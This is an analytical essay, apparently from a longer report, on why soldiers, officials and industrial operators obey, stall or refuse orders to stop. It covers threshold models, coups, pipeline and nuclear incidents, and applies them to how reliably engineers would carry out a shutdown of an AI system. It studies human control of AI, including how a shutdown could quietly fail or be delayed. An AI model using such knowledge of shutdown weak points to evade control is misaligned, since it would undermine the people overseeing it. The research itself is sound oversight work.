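So the ruler failed to get what he wanted from his army slightly more than half the time. But these were rare cases in which protest had grown large enough to threaten the regime, often after the police had failed. People may also have protested in such numbers partly because the army already looked unreliable. If the researchers had counted every order to control a crowd, the share of soldiers who obeyed would surely have been much higher.

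Rulers whose orders were obeyed still lost office in 12 of the 19 crackdowns, mostly through pressure from inside their own regimes. When the military shifted its loyalty, the ruler normally lost office within a year. The one exception, Madagascar's president, gave in to the protesters and lost an election soon afterwards.

Croissant and colleagues explain the different responses with a model in which the ruler must make a crackdown the best option for his generals. Whether he can do so depends mainly on how he controls the army, how divided it is, how broad the protest movement is, and how far the generals have already abused human rights. Officers who have committed abuses have more to fear from a new government. Croissant describes these explanations as preliminary. The dataset also counts Tunisia's army as having joined the opposition, although what the army did is disputed.

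### What could be measured before a crisis

Several of the conditions that seem to have mattered in these armies exist in any organisation, and someone could measure them before an emergency.

Whether people see the task as part of their job is probably the easiest factor to check. An AI company can ask its on-call engineers whether they think they are entitled to stop another team's work, and it can look up how often they have done so. Past practice is the better guide, because the armies that obeyed had mostly done the same job before, and people risk nothing by saying in a survey that they would act.

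A company can also work out what each person in the chain of command would lose by carrying out a shutdown order. The example of Egypt's generals suggests counting future income as well as current pay, which for an engineer would include unsold shares and the prospect of promotion. An outside authority should do the same for the company's executives, because they may be unwilling to shut the system down even when everyone below them is willing.

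Supervision can also be measured by establishing, for each step, who would notice if the order were not carried out, how quickly they would notice and what they could do about it. The audits in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would provide this kind of supervision, but only at the level of the company. A manager would not learn from them whether the engineer on shift had quietly put off the shutdown for an hour.

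A chart of formal authority may mislead on its own. It should be paired with a chart of who hires, pays and can dismiss each person, the powers al-Ahmar had over his troops. Where the two charts differ, a drill could include an order from the formal authority that the person's immediate boss appears to oppose.

Subordinates' expectations about whether the authoriser will stay in charge are harder to measure because they can change within days. OpenAI's staff may have been judging whether the board would last in November 2023, when most of them threatened to leave unless it resigned. An organisation can at least ask beforehand whether the authoriser could be dismissed during a dispute and who would publicly back the decision. Subordinates also consider what they expect one another to do, so one refusal can lead to many more.

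These measurements would need repeating because loyalties can change. Al-Ahmar had been the president's ally for years, and a survey of Yemen's officers in January 2011 would probably have recorded him as loyal.

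## How one refusal spreads to others: 1989 and later crises

An officer who refuses an order alone may go to prison, but if every officer refuses, there may be nobody left to arrest them. Each officer's risk depends on what the others do, so an officer who thinks an order is wrong may obey it only because he expects everyone else to. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. It could explain why armies with similar interests and structures sometimes behave in opposite ways, and why people close to the events are often surprised by the outcome.

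### Ten officers and one order

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the costs. His main example is a riot, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice whose costs depend on how many others make it, and refusing an order is such a choice.

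Suppose ten officers receive an order to clear a square, and each can see who has refused so far. Officer A will refuse no matter what the others do, so his threshold is zero. In the first group below, B and C will each refuse once two others have. D needs three others, E needs four, and so on up to J, who needs all nine. The second group is the same except that B needs only one.

| Officer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Refusals in the end |
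|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Second group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

In the first group, A refuses, but one refusal is not enough for B or C to join, so the other nine officers clear the square. In the second, B follows A, C follows the two of them, and so on until all ten have refused. The average threshold is 4.6 in the first group and 4.5 in the second, so a survey of the officers' attitudes would find almost no difference. Afterwards, people would probably call the first group loyal and the second mutinous. In Granovetter's version with 100 people, changing one person's threshold cuts the number of rioters from 100 to 1. He warns that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

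Let r(t) be the share of the group that has refused by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or less. His general rule is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the first group, one-tenth have refused after A, and only one-tenth have a threshold of one-tenth or less, so the refusals stop there.

The example also shows that the effect of replacing an officer depends on which one the commander replaces. If he swaps A for someone who would never refuse, and does it before the others notice, all ten officers in the second group obey. Replacing E instead would stop the refusals at four, and replacing J would stop them at nine.

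### Why thresholds are hard to see

Nobody knows these thresholds in advance, and people have reasons to conceal them. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argues that people who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. Each person weighs the rewards and punishments for a public position against the discomfort of pretending. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* describes the threshold as the point at which continuing to pretend is worse for someone than joining the opposition. A minor event can then start a bandwagon. Once people reveal the complaints they had hidden, the revolution looks inevitable in hindsight.

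Kuran worked this out from the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions, before the Berlin Wall fell. He applied it to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), where he predicted that revolutions would continue to surprise the world. That prediction is rather hard to disprove, because the theory doesn't require a cascade to happen at any particular time, so a year without a revolution is as consistent with it as a surprising revolution. Cascades are rare, and *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) reports computer simulations that test whether Kuran's model can explain both why they are possible and why they seldom occur.

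The officers in Granovetter's model also never change their minds or act on a whim. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave each person a small chance of acting against their threshold. This made the group's behavior easier to predict, and the effect was stronger in larger groups.

To see why, suppose each of the nine obedient officers in the first group of ten has a 5 per cent chance of refusing anyway, for some private reason. Any one of those refusals brings the total to two, which is enough for B and C to refuse, and then everyone else. The chance of at least one is about 37 per cent. In a group of 100 people with the same kind of gap, it is over 99 per cent. (This ignores people who refuse and then lose their nerve, which Macy and Evtushenko allow for.) A shutdown that depended on a few engineers would be closer to the case of the ten officers,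 so the outcome might depend on one person's mood.

### Leipzig and Bornholmer Strasse

On Monday 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in communist East Germany. According to *What's the tipping point for revolution?*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, the security forces had live ammunition and orders to suppress the "counterrevolution". They didn't fire, and their superiors pulled back 8,000 police and the reinforcements behind them.

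The men in charge in Leipzig had general instructions to stop the protests, but no clear order from East Berlin about a crowd that large. Helmut Hackenberg, the ruling party's acting chief in the district, telephoned Egon Krenz, a member of the party's leadership in the capital, who promised to call back but did so only after Hackenberg had withdrawn the police. Three other local party officials had joined the conductor Kurt Masur in an appeal for calm, which the city broadcast over loudspeakers, so any policeman in the street could hear that his superiors were divided.

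Leipzig is a poor example of refusals spreading through a chain of command, because no subordinate had to refuse anything. The threshold model fits the demonstrators much better. People who had stayed at home on 9 October learned that the police had let the march pass, and more than 100,000 marched the following Monday. The security forces may have been frightened as well. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (Bleiker, 1993) quotes a member of the Stasi, the secret police, who thought that his side had feared the people more than the people had reason to fear it.

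A month later, on the evening of 9 November, a party spokesman mistakenly told journalists that East Germans could travel to the West immediately. Crowds went to the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in Berlin, where Harald Jäger, a Stasi lieutenant colonel, was the senior passport officer on duty. He rang his superiors repeatedly. They first told him to send people away, and later to let the loudest leave but stamp their papers so that they couldn't return. Seeing this, the rest of the crowd became louder. Jäger heard one superior ask whether he was simply afraid. At about 11.30 pm, Jäger ordered his men to open the gate.

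Jäger was disobeying a standing rule, but nobody had given him an instruction he could use. Guards opened the other Berlin crossings around midnight. They may have heard about Bornholmer Strasse, but they also faced the same crowds and the same lack of instructions, so some would probably have opened their gates anyway.

### Romania's army changes sides

Romania's soldiers did fire on demonstrators in the city of Timișoara from 17 December 1989, and by 20 December commanders had withdrawn troops from its streets. The protests reached Bucharest on 21 December, and soldiers and police killed people there overnight.

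On the morning of 22 December the defence minister, Vasile Milea, died of a gunshot wound. A later official investigation concluded that he had killed himself, but many soldiers thought President Nicolae Ceaușescu had ordered his death. General Victor Stănculescu took over and sent the troops back to barracks. Ceaușescu fled by helicopter at about noon, and the army went over to the revolution.

The army was killing protesters on Thursday night and had joined them by Friday afternoon. This looks like a cascade, but two things happened that aren't in the ten-officer example. Milea's death probably changed many officers' minds at once, without any of them needing to see a colleague refuse. And after Stănculescu's order, soldiers could stop defending Ceaușescu by obeying, much as al-Ahmar's men did in Yemen in 2011.

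The killing continued after the change of sides. More than 1,000 people died in the revolution, most of them after Ceaușescu had fled, when soldiers and armed civilians fired on supposed terrorists and often on each other. Many of those firing no longer knew who was in command or which of the other armed men were on their side.

### A general who refused alone

On 25 November 2025 a six-hour video of a secret Chinese court-martial appeared online, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). Major General Xu Qinxian, who had commanded the 38th Group Army, was on trial for refusing to lead it into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The trial took place on 17 March 1990, according to Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025).

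The fullest account of the refusal is Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), an English transcript that summarises some of the testimony. At about 4 pm on 18 May 1989, Xu went to the regional headquarters from hospital, where he had passed a kidney stone the day before. Senior officers told him to send 15,000 men and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles to Beijing by 20 May. When he asked what the "other weapons" on the list were, they told him heavy machine guns.

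Xu then objected that this was a political movement that needed a political solution, and that if force was necessary, the police should be enough. He suggested that the army wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He said good and bad people were mixed together here, unlike in a battle, where the lines are clear. He wanted the country's leading bodies to meet and discuss it first. When his superiors insisted that he at least pass the order on, he told them, "Superiors can appoint me, and they can also dismiss me."

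Xu called the 38th's political commissar, Wang Fuyi, on a secure line, passed on the order and added that he could not command the operation himself. Colleagues tried to change Xu's mind that evening, and one visited him in hospital. Xu told the court that he thought the unit should carry out the order, but that he was personally unwilling to take part.

The operation went ahead under other officers, and soldiers of the 38th were among those who shot civilians on the night of 3 June. In the model, Xu was officer A. His superiors had sixteen days to replace him, and he had done nothing to make his refusal hard to work around. His lawyer called the refusal "passive non-execution" and distinguished it from obstructing the troops or inciting them to rebel. Xu faced prison and had good reason to play down what he had done, but the prosecution accepted that he had conveyed the order and argued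 only that his superiors had forced him to.

His example could still have spread, because the refusal was widely known. Prosecutors read out foreign news reports of it and leaflets from the square that called him a hero of democracy, and they blamed him for the publicity. The protests drew enormous crowds, the press was sympathetic and the country's leadership was divided, but Bou Nassif points out that these advantages were not enough without a defection by the armed forces. One general's refusal did not amount to such a defection, even though it was famous.

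*More on the court-martial of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), which draws on The New York Times, reports that Xu received a five-year sentence and died in 2021. He told a Hong Kong newspaper in 2011 that he had no regrets. His refusal kept him out of the massacre but did not prevent it. An engineer who refused on principle to shut down an AI system, but gave a colleague the password, would similarly do little to prevent the shutdown.

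### Moscow, August 1991

Eight senior Soviet officials declared a state of emergency on 19 August 1991 and tried to take power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. Siegelbaum's *The August Coup* describes how Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, then still a Soviet republic, openly resisted them. Soldiers in Moscow therefore had two rival authorities. The coup leaders were issuing orders through the Defence Ministry, while Yeltsin was in the Russian parliament building, the White House, with a growing crowd outside.

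In the best-known version, the KGB's elite Alpha Group saved Yeltsin by refusing to storm the building. Associated Press' *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men Who Had the Guts* reports that he told this story on television within days. KGB leaders summoned about 20 commanders one by one and threatened them with court-martial and execution, but none gave in. The leaders then gathered them all in a gym, where they refused again. The attack slipped from 6 pm on 20 August to 8 pm, 10 pm, 1 am and 3 am. By dawn nobody had taken the building, and the coup collapsed.

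Under the threshold model, it was sensible to see the commanders separately, because none of them could be sure what the others had said, but it was a mistake to gather the men in the gym, where each could see that others felt as he did.

But Yeltsin was hardly a neutral witness, and other testimony gives refusals a smaller part. Almost all the top commanders carried out the plotters' first orders. On 20 August senior officers met to plan the assault on the White House, and nobody objected. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, later testified that he had thought the plan dubious but kept this to himself. At the same time, he and the head of the air force, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, were privately promising Yeltsin that they would defy an order to attack. This was preference falsification, and if several of the generals had the same doubts, none of them could tell from the others'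 behaviour.

According to The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup*, Grachev also claimed to have refused an order to arrest Yeltsin on 19 August. That claim is hard to reconcile with his silence at the meeting the next day. Time's *Postmortem Anatomy of A Coup* gives two further versions. In one, General Alexander Lebed upset the plan by having the tanks outside the White House turn their guns away from it. In the other, Shaposhnikov and Grachev flatly refused to order an attack. Five official investigations did not settle the matter in public. According to *Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup* (1996), only one was open, and five years later nobody had published its transcripts in Russian.

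The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, halted the troops that night. Desk Russie's *Thirty Years Since the August Coup* (2021) describes him as stunned by Alpha's refusal, and soon afterwards he learned that three civilians had died in a clash with soldiers. Other units could still have attacked, but a report on the size of the crowd seems to have influenced him strongly, so he may have given up mainly because he did not want a massacre.

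The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains coups, including this one, as coordination problems among officers. In his theory, which War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* summarises, officers back whichever side they expect their peers to back, even if they dislike it. The plotters had far more force than Yeltsin, but he was better at persuading officers that the coup would fail, partly through misinformation. The plotters made this easier by appearing at a televised press conference where the hands of their acting president, Gennady Yanayev, visibly shook. In Leningrad, the regional commander announced the emergency on television, but by the early hours of 21 August, with the coup failing, he had become neutral.

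Singh's theory also implies that senior plotters should usually win, because they are in the best position to convince everyone else that they will. The Moscow coup is hard to reconcile with this, because it failed even though, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, all the high-level officers supported it. That description overstates their support if two of them were already making promises to Yeltsin. A reviewer in Australian Outlook objects more broadly that the theory assumes officers care more about avoiding a fight within the army than about their own beliefs, and that the statistical evidence for it consists of two correlations, one between coup success and the plotters' rank and the other between coup success and past outcomes. Senior officers may simply win more often because they command more force.

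### Seoul, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitution lets a majority of the Assembly's members end martial law, so members hurried to the building, and some climbed the fence to get in. About two and a half hours after the declaration, at around 1 am, the 190 members present, out of 300, all voted to end it.

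Several officers later testified about orders to prevent that vote. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the army's special forces, told the Constitutional Court in February 2025 that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the door and bring out the people inside. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command told the same court that his commander had ordered him to bring out lawmakers. Cho called back a few minutes later to argue that this was not his unit's job, and told the troops who were following to wait on the far side of a bridge. In April a special forces battalion commander, Kim Hyung-ki, told a criminal court that he had received such an order but had not passed it on to his men.

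Another colonel had already delayed the special forces' helicopters by about 40 minutes. They needed clearance to enter restricted airspace over Seoul, and he withheld it because nobody would tell him what the flight was for.

Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers, but the Constitutional Court believed the officers and removed him from office on 4 April 2025. The court attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively. In February 2026 a court in Seoul sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. By then the government had decorated some of the officers who held back, including Cho.

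Most of this was shirking, and it came after police and soldiers had already done much of what they were told. Police closed the Assembly's gates, helicopters landed, and soldiers broke windows to get inside. The officers balked at one order, to remove the lawmakers. They also testified after Yoon had lost, when anyone who had taken part might face charges and so had a strong reason to recall stalling. The helicopters' late arrival is better evidence, because it does not depend on anyone's account of his motives.

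One officer's refusal doesn't seem to have set off the next. The officers served in different units and mostly learned of each other's choices later. But they could all see the Assembly on live television, and all knew about the army's massacre of protesters in Gwangju in 1980, which South Koreans now regard as a crime.

### Silence, telephone calls and replacements

Hackenberg and Jäger both asked for instructions and received none they could use. That made it less dangerous to hold back, since neither was openly defying anyone. OpenAI's on-call staff also had no order from above on 27 June 2026, but they let the test run continue rather than stopping it. Without instructions, people tend to do whatever seems least drastic, and an engineer may well think that means leaving the system on.

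Many of the disputed orders were oral. Kwak testified about a telephone call, officers told Xu his task in a conference room, and Lebed recalled that his orders in Moscow came by telephone and never in writing, according to The Moscow Times. Subordinates given oral orders have good reason to stall, because if the plan fails they have no proof of the order and the person who gave it can deny it. But it is unclear how much difference a written order makes by itself. Anthropic complied in June 2026 only after a letter arrived, though the letter also contained legal threats, and the 38th Group Army went into Beijing without Xu on an order that he had passed on by telephone.

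Time affected whether a commander could replace people who refused. China's leaders had more than two weeks, the Moscow plotters had less than three days, and Yoon had a couple of hours. An authoriser ordering a shutdown in an emergency would probably have about as little time as Yoon did, and so would need to know beforehand who else could carry out the order.

### Where the threshold model fits badly

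When several people refuse on the same night, it is hard to tell whether they influenced one another or reacted to the same event. Milea's death, the live broadcast from Seoul and the crowds at the Berlin crossings could each have led many people to refuse without looking at what their colleagues were doing. Anyone trying to prevent refusals needs to know the difference, because isolating the first person to refuse stops imitation but has no effect on a shared cause.

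The model also treats everyone as equals who watch one another. Armies have ranks, and a general who changes sides can order his troops to follow, as Stănculescu did. Kuran's version partly addresses this by giving some people more weight than others, but the weights measure influence on public opinion, not a commander's power to decide what his subordinates hear. Kim Hyung-ki never gave his men the order to remove lawmakers, so they did not have to choose whether to obey it.

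The model also leaves out an authoriser who anticipates refusals. Hackenberg withdrew the police, and Yazov halted the army, before many of their subordinates had to choose whether to obey, because neither commander was confident enough that they would. Few men in either city openly refused, but this doesn't show whether the others would have obeyed.

Thresholds are nearly impossible to measure before the event, and afterwards some set of thresholds can be found to fit any result. If all ten officers obey, we can infer that nobody had a threshold of zero, and if four refuse, that the other six all had thresholds above four. The model is therefore much more useful for explaining why forecasts fail than for making them. An organisation could still test one part of it, the claim that people behave differently when they can see what their colleagues have decided. A company could run the same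 shutdown drill twice, once with the engineers in a shared chat and once with each engineer alone, and compare how many carried out the order.

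## Whether operators stop a costly process when the danger is uncertain

Officers in Moscow and Seoul had to wonder who would be in charge the next morning. The staff of an oil platform, a pipeline or a trading firm seldom have that worry, and stopping their process would not normally injure anyone. If they fail to stop it when they should, it is probably because they know stopping will be expensive but don't know whether the danger is real, not because they are disloyal.

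The earlier break-even formula applies here with a small change. Stopping is right when p × H is greater than C, where p is still the chance that the danger is real, H is the harm that stopping now would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping. H covers only harm that has not happened yet, so it can shrink while people wait.

Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, faced such a choice in July 2010, when one of its oil pipelines gave strange readings after bursting near Marshall, Michigan. Staff restarted the line twice. The US National Transportation Safety Board calculated that these restarts released 81 per cent of the spilled oil (*Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release*, 2012). The clean-up had cost about $767 million by October 2011. If the cost was proportional to the amount of oil, leaving the line off would have saved about $620 million.

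The line was out of service until September, which cost Enbridge $13.2 million in revenue, or at most about $360,000 a day. Given what the clean-up cost, waiting a day for someone to inspect the pipe was worthwhile if the chance of a rupture was above roughly one in 1,700. The staff could not have known the clean-up cost in advance, and refineries waiting for the oil would also have lost money. But even if the delay had cost $10 million, a 2 per cent chance of a rupture would have justified it.

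That rule is hard to follow. An operator who stopped whenever the chance of disaster was one in 1,700 would stop unnecessarily 1,699 times for every time the danger was real. Each time, he would face the imbalance that the Second Thoughts essay describes between a certain loss that people could blame on him and a possible disaster that would mostly hurt strangers.

### Seventeen hours at Marshall

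But the NTSB found that Enbridge's control-room operators had final authority to stop the flow, without fear of repercussions from the company, so fear of blame probably doesn't explain what happened at Marshall.

The pipe burst at 5:58 pm on Sunday 25 July, just as an operator in Edmonton was shutting the line down for a planned ten-hour break. Alarms appeared at once, including one for a severe leak. The analyst responsible for the leak-detection software attributed it to column separation, a bubble of vapour in the pipe that can produce similar readings. The alarm cleared because the oil had stopped flowing, and the operator on the next shift said nobody had told him about the alarm.

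The operator restarted the line at 4:04 am. Company rules required him to shut it down if he could not restore the column of oil within ten minutes, but a colleague pointed a shift supervisor to an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time. The operator pumped for about an hour while the pressure beyond Marshall stayed close to zero. He told a colleague at the receiving terminal that either the line had drained during the break "or else I'm leaking. One of the two." He was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, and the terminal had received 71,062 gallons since the restart.

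After that attempt, the on-call manager joined a phone call. The analyst called the alarm false, and the manager told them to try again. They tried for half an hour. The terminal operator had already said he suspected a leak. Later that morning, a third shift asked a regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. He didn't think they should, because nobody had phoned and he believed somebody would have smelled a rupture on such a fine day. He was willing to let them start the line a third time.

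People in Marshall had been calling 911 rather than Enbridge since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had looked for a gas leak and found none, and dispatchers told later callers that the fire department had already investigated. At 11:17 am a gas company worker called Enbridge to report oil in a creek. Staff closed the valves on either side of the break within about a minute.

The shutdown itself was therefore easy, and the line was already off for most of the 17 hours. Enbridge's staff made the mistake of restarting it before ruling out a leak. They could have checked for one fairly easily, since the land around Marshall is flat and column separation usually occurs where a pipe changes height. No one in the control room called anyone in Marshall to ask.

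The NTSB puts much of the blame on how the team worked. The analyst's job was to say whether an alarm was valid, but he also proposed a cause and a remedy, and his superiors deferred to him. The NTSB compares this with a 1990 runway collision in Detroit, where an airline captain had let his first officer navigate. Something similar could happen if an AI company's on-call manager deferred to whoever had built the monitor.

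### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in shares listed in the United States. On 1 August 2012, its software began buying and selling shares that nobody had ordered. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, so that server still had an old program that did not keep count of what it had traded. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reports that the software turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

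Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails naming the error before the market opened at 9:30 am. Nobody had designed those messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior employees could see a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but they could not quickly tell where it was coming from.

The technology team looked for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started the old program on those servers too.

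The Knight case is only partly about uncertain danger, because the staff could see within minutes that something was badly wrong, though they may not have known how much Knight would lose. They were unsure of the cause and apparently tried to find it first, although they could have disconnected the system without knowing it. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide employees in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

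### Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon

The severity of a disaster at one site may depend on whether people at another site stop their own work. Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, exploded at about 10 pm on 6 July 1988, and 167 people died. Two other platforms, Tartan and Claymore, sent oil ashore through a pipeline that joined Piper Alpha's. Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, report that Tartan began shutting down its oil production at about 10:40 and Claymore at about 11. Until then, oil from both platforms could flow back to Piper Alpha, where a valve had apparently failed to close tightly. This oil fed a fire that heated the gas pipes until they burst.

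The crews on Tartan and Claymore could see the fire but did not feel entitled to stop production without instructions from shore, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. An article in The Conversation argues that whoever shut down production would have expected it to end his career. Macleod and Richardson explain the delay more simply, saying that the first explosions cut off communications with Piper Alpha. These explanations are compatible, because a manager who feared for his career might well have waited for a call from Piper Alpha that could not get through.

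Stopping the gas would almost certainly not have helped, because the crews could not have emptied the pipes in time. Macleod and Richardson think that stopping the oil probably would have helped, but that Piper Alpha was doomed once the first gas pipe burst at about 10:20. The neighbouring managers therefore had perhaps twenty minutes in which stopping could have saved the platform. H had probably fallen a long way by the time Tartan acted.

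On Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, the crew had even less time. Drilling mud overflowed onto the rig floor at 9:40 pm on 20 April 2010, and explosions shook the rig about eight minutes later, according to a chronology by the consultancy Human Reliability. Eleven people died. The crew had tried to close the well before the explosions. They also had an emergency disconnect, which was supposed to seal the well and release the rig from it.

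Patrick O'Bryan, a BP executive, testified that the rig's captain, Curt Kuchta, told the crew not to start safety systems without permission from the top drilling manager. This delayed the systems until minutes after the explosion, according to SEJ's *BP Manager Cites Rig's Safety-System Delay as Trial Ends*. BP had an interest in blaming Transocean, which owned the rig and employed Kuchta. The chain of command was also less clear than in the other cases. Ships and Oil notes that Coast Guard investigators examined how the rig's dual command affected decisions.

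The delay may have made no difference to the well. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the explosion had probably triggered an automatic system for cutting the drill pipe and sealing the well, and that this system failed (CSB 2016). The explosion may also have damaged the cables that carried emergency commands to the seabed. If so, disconnecting would have helped only before the explosion, when the crew still hoped to control the well by less drastic means.

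### Colonial Pipeline's fast stop

Operators can also stop a very large system within about an hour. Just before 5 am on 7 May 2021, an employee of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American East Coast, found a ransom note from hackers on an office computer system. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, testified that the employee told the control-room supervisor, who ordered a halt. Staff began shutting down the pipeline at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles of it were shut down.

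Colonial Pipeline did not know whether the attackers could reach the computers that ran its pipeline. It stopped the pipeline to keep the malicious software from spreading to those computers, if it had not already. Blount, the company's chief executive, told senators that he had feared far worse consequences given the uncertainty, Fortune (2021) reports. The shutdown was very costly. It lasted six days, and drivers in the Southeast bought fuel in a panic until many filling stations ran out.

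Colonial's supervisor had clearer evidence than Enbridge's operators, because a ransom note has no innocent explanation, whereas a leak alarm could mean a bubble in the pipe. Enbridge's operators also had the authority to stop the flow, but they deferred to an analyst who offered an innocent explanation. KVIA's *Colonial Pipeline CEO grilled on Capitol Hill after crippling ransomware attack* quotes Blount saying that employees did "what they were trained to do". He was defending an expensive decision, but the speed of the shutdown supports his claim.

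These cases can show how operators come to carry on when they should stop, but the four-in-five failure rate among them can't be applied to operators in general. Official inquiries mostly study disasters, and the Senate questioned Blount because his company's shutdown had itself disrupted the country. Suppose operators face 1,000 ambiguous alarms, wrongly carry on after ten of them, and make one correct stop so disruptive that it leads to a hearing. Someone who read only the eleven resulting reports would think operators nearly always fail, although they had made the right decision 99 per cent of the time.

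### The stop order at Fukushima

Operators can also get orders to stop a process that should continue. After the tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, its reactors needed water to cool their fuel. At about noon the next day, the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, ordered preparations to pump seawater into reactor 1, and the president of TEPCO, the plant's owner, approved. TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* also records that headquarters, not the plant's staff, later decided to halt the pumping.

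An explosion at 3:36 pm damaged the hoses, so pumping did not begin until 7:04. Prime Minister Naoto Kan, unaware that it had started, worried that seawater might restart the nuclear chain reaction. According to Wikipedia's *Masao Yoshida (nuclear engineer)*, headquarters told Yoshida at 7:25 to stop because of the prime minister's "mood". Kan then learned there was no such risk, and at 7:55 he ordered pumping to resume.

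Seawater injection at Fukushima Dai-ichi had never stopped. The Japan Times (2011) reports that the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, told workers to ignore the order he was about to give, and then ordered them to stop. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, explains that headquarters could hear announcements in the plant's emergency room by teleconference. Yoshida therefore probably gave the order for headquarters to hear. Some people criticised him for acting alone, and others thought he had kept the crisis from getting worse.

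The order was mistaken because the pumping was a safety measure. A damaged reactor stays hot whether or not anyone is running it, so stopping the water increases the danger. The closest equivalent for an AI company would be an order to switch off the monitoring software that was restraining a dangerous agent.

Yoshida was right about the water, but he was not well informed about everything else. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) found that even the 27 people at the plant's emergency table did not share information well. They had not learned that the control room generally doubted whether a backup cooling device was working. A manager with such incomplete information could easily have been wrong about another order.

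Yoshida's refusal worked because he kept it secret. His superiors thought he had obeyed, so they had no reason to replace him. Xu Qinxian was replaced after he told his superiors that he would not lead his troops into Beijing. But if the seawater had started the feared chain reaction, Yoshida's superiors would have been looking for another cause while the water was still going in. An authoriser who relied on an engineer's word that an AI system was off could make the same mistake.

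### How teams lose track, fall back on habit or get used to warnings

Organisational researchers have tried to explain such failures without assuming that anyone was cowardly or foolish. Karl Weick's *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993) reinterprets the 1949 forest fire at Mann Gulch, Montana. A crew of firefighters parachuted in, expecting to control the fire by the next morning, but the fire crossed the gulch and came uphill towards them faster than they could run. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit a second fire in the grass ahead, lay down in the ashes and called to the others to join him. None of them did, and thirteen men died, while Dodge survived.

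Weick argues that the crew stopped understanding the situation and stopped functioning as a group at the same time. Once the fire no longer made sense to them, they had no reason to trust a foreman who seemed to be starting another fire. His account suggests that members of an on-call team facing an unfamiliar kind of incident might stop coordinating and each act on their own theory of what was happening. They might ignore a correct shutdown order if it looked absurd and nobody had time to explain it.

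That fits the poor communication at Fukushima better than it fits Marshall, where the staff shared a mistaken understanding for most of the night. Weick also studied only one disaster, so he could not compare the crew with others that had held together.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed a different mechanism in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), which draws together earlier research on individuals, groups and organisations. They argue that people under threat take in less information, leave more decisions to those at the top and fall back on what they have practised most. This helps if the threat is familiar but does harm if it is new.

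On-call engineers mostly practise keeping a service running, so under threat they would probably look for the fault and try to restore normal operation. Knight's staff did something like this when they removed the newest code, a common first response to a software fault. Waiting for the top drilling manager's permission on Deepwater Horizon would also fit this pattern, if O'Bryan's testimony is accurate. At Colonial, the trained response was to stop, and this served people well.

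The theory is less useful when nobody can say beforehand which habit will suit the emergency. It also applies only when people feel threatened. Enbridge's staff were puzzled and sometimes uneasy, but they mostly behaved as though they were managing an awkward start-up.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains Marshall better. She found that NASA and its contractors had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights and gradually came to accept it because each flight returned safely. The NTSB cites her work in its account of Enbridge's ten-minute rule. Enbridge had adopted the limit after an accident in 1991, but one operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding it. Leak alarms often turned out to be column separation, and each time staff carried on and nothing happened, the next exception seemed more reasonable.

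Similar habits had developed elsewhere. Knight's employees had learned to leave a certain kind of email unread. On Deepwater Horizon, the crew set some gas detectors not to sound the general alarm because false alarms woke people up. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* points out that the bridge could still see those alarms on its control panel. Piper Alpha's crew switched the automatic fire pumps to manual whenever divers were in the water, so that the divers wouldn't be sucked into the intakes. Diving was so common that the pumps were on manual most of the time. On the night of the fire, nobody could get through the smoke and flames to start them, and the platform's own system put no water on the fire.

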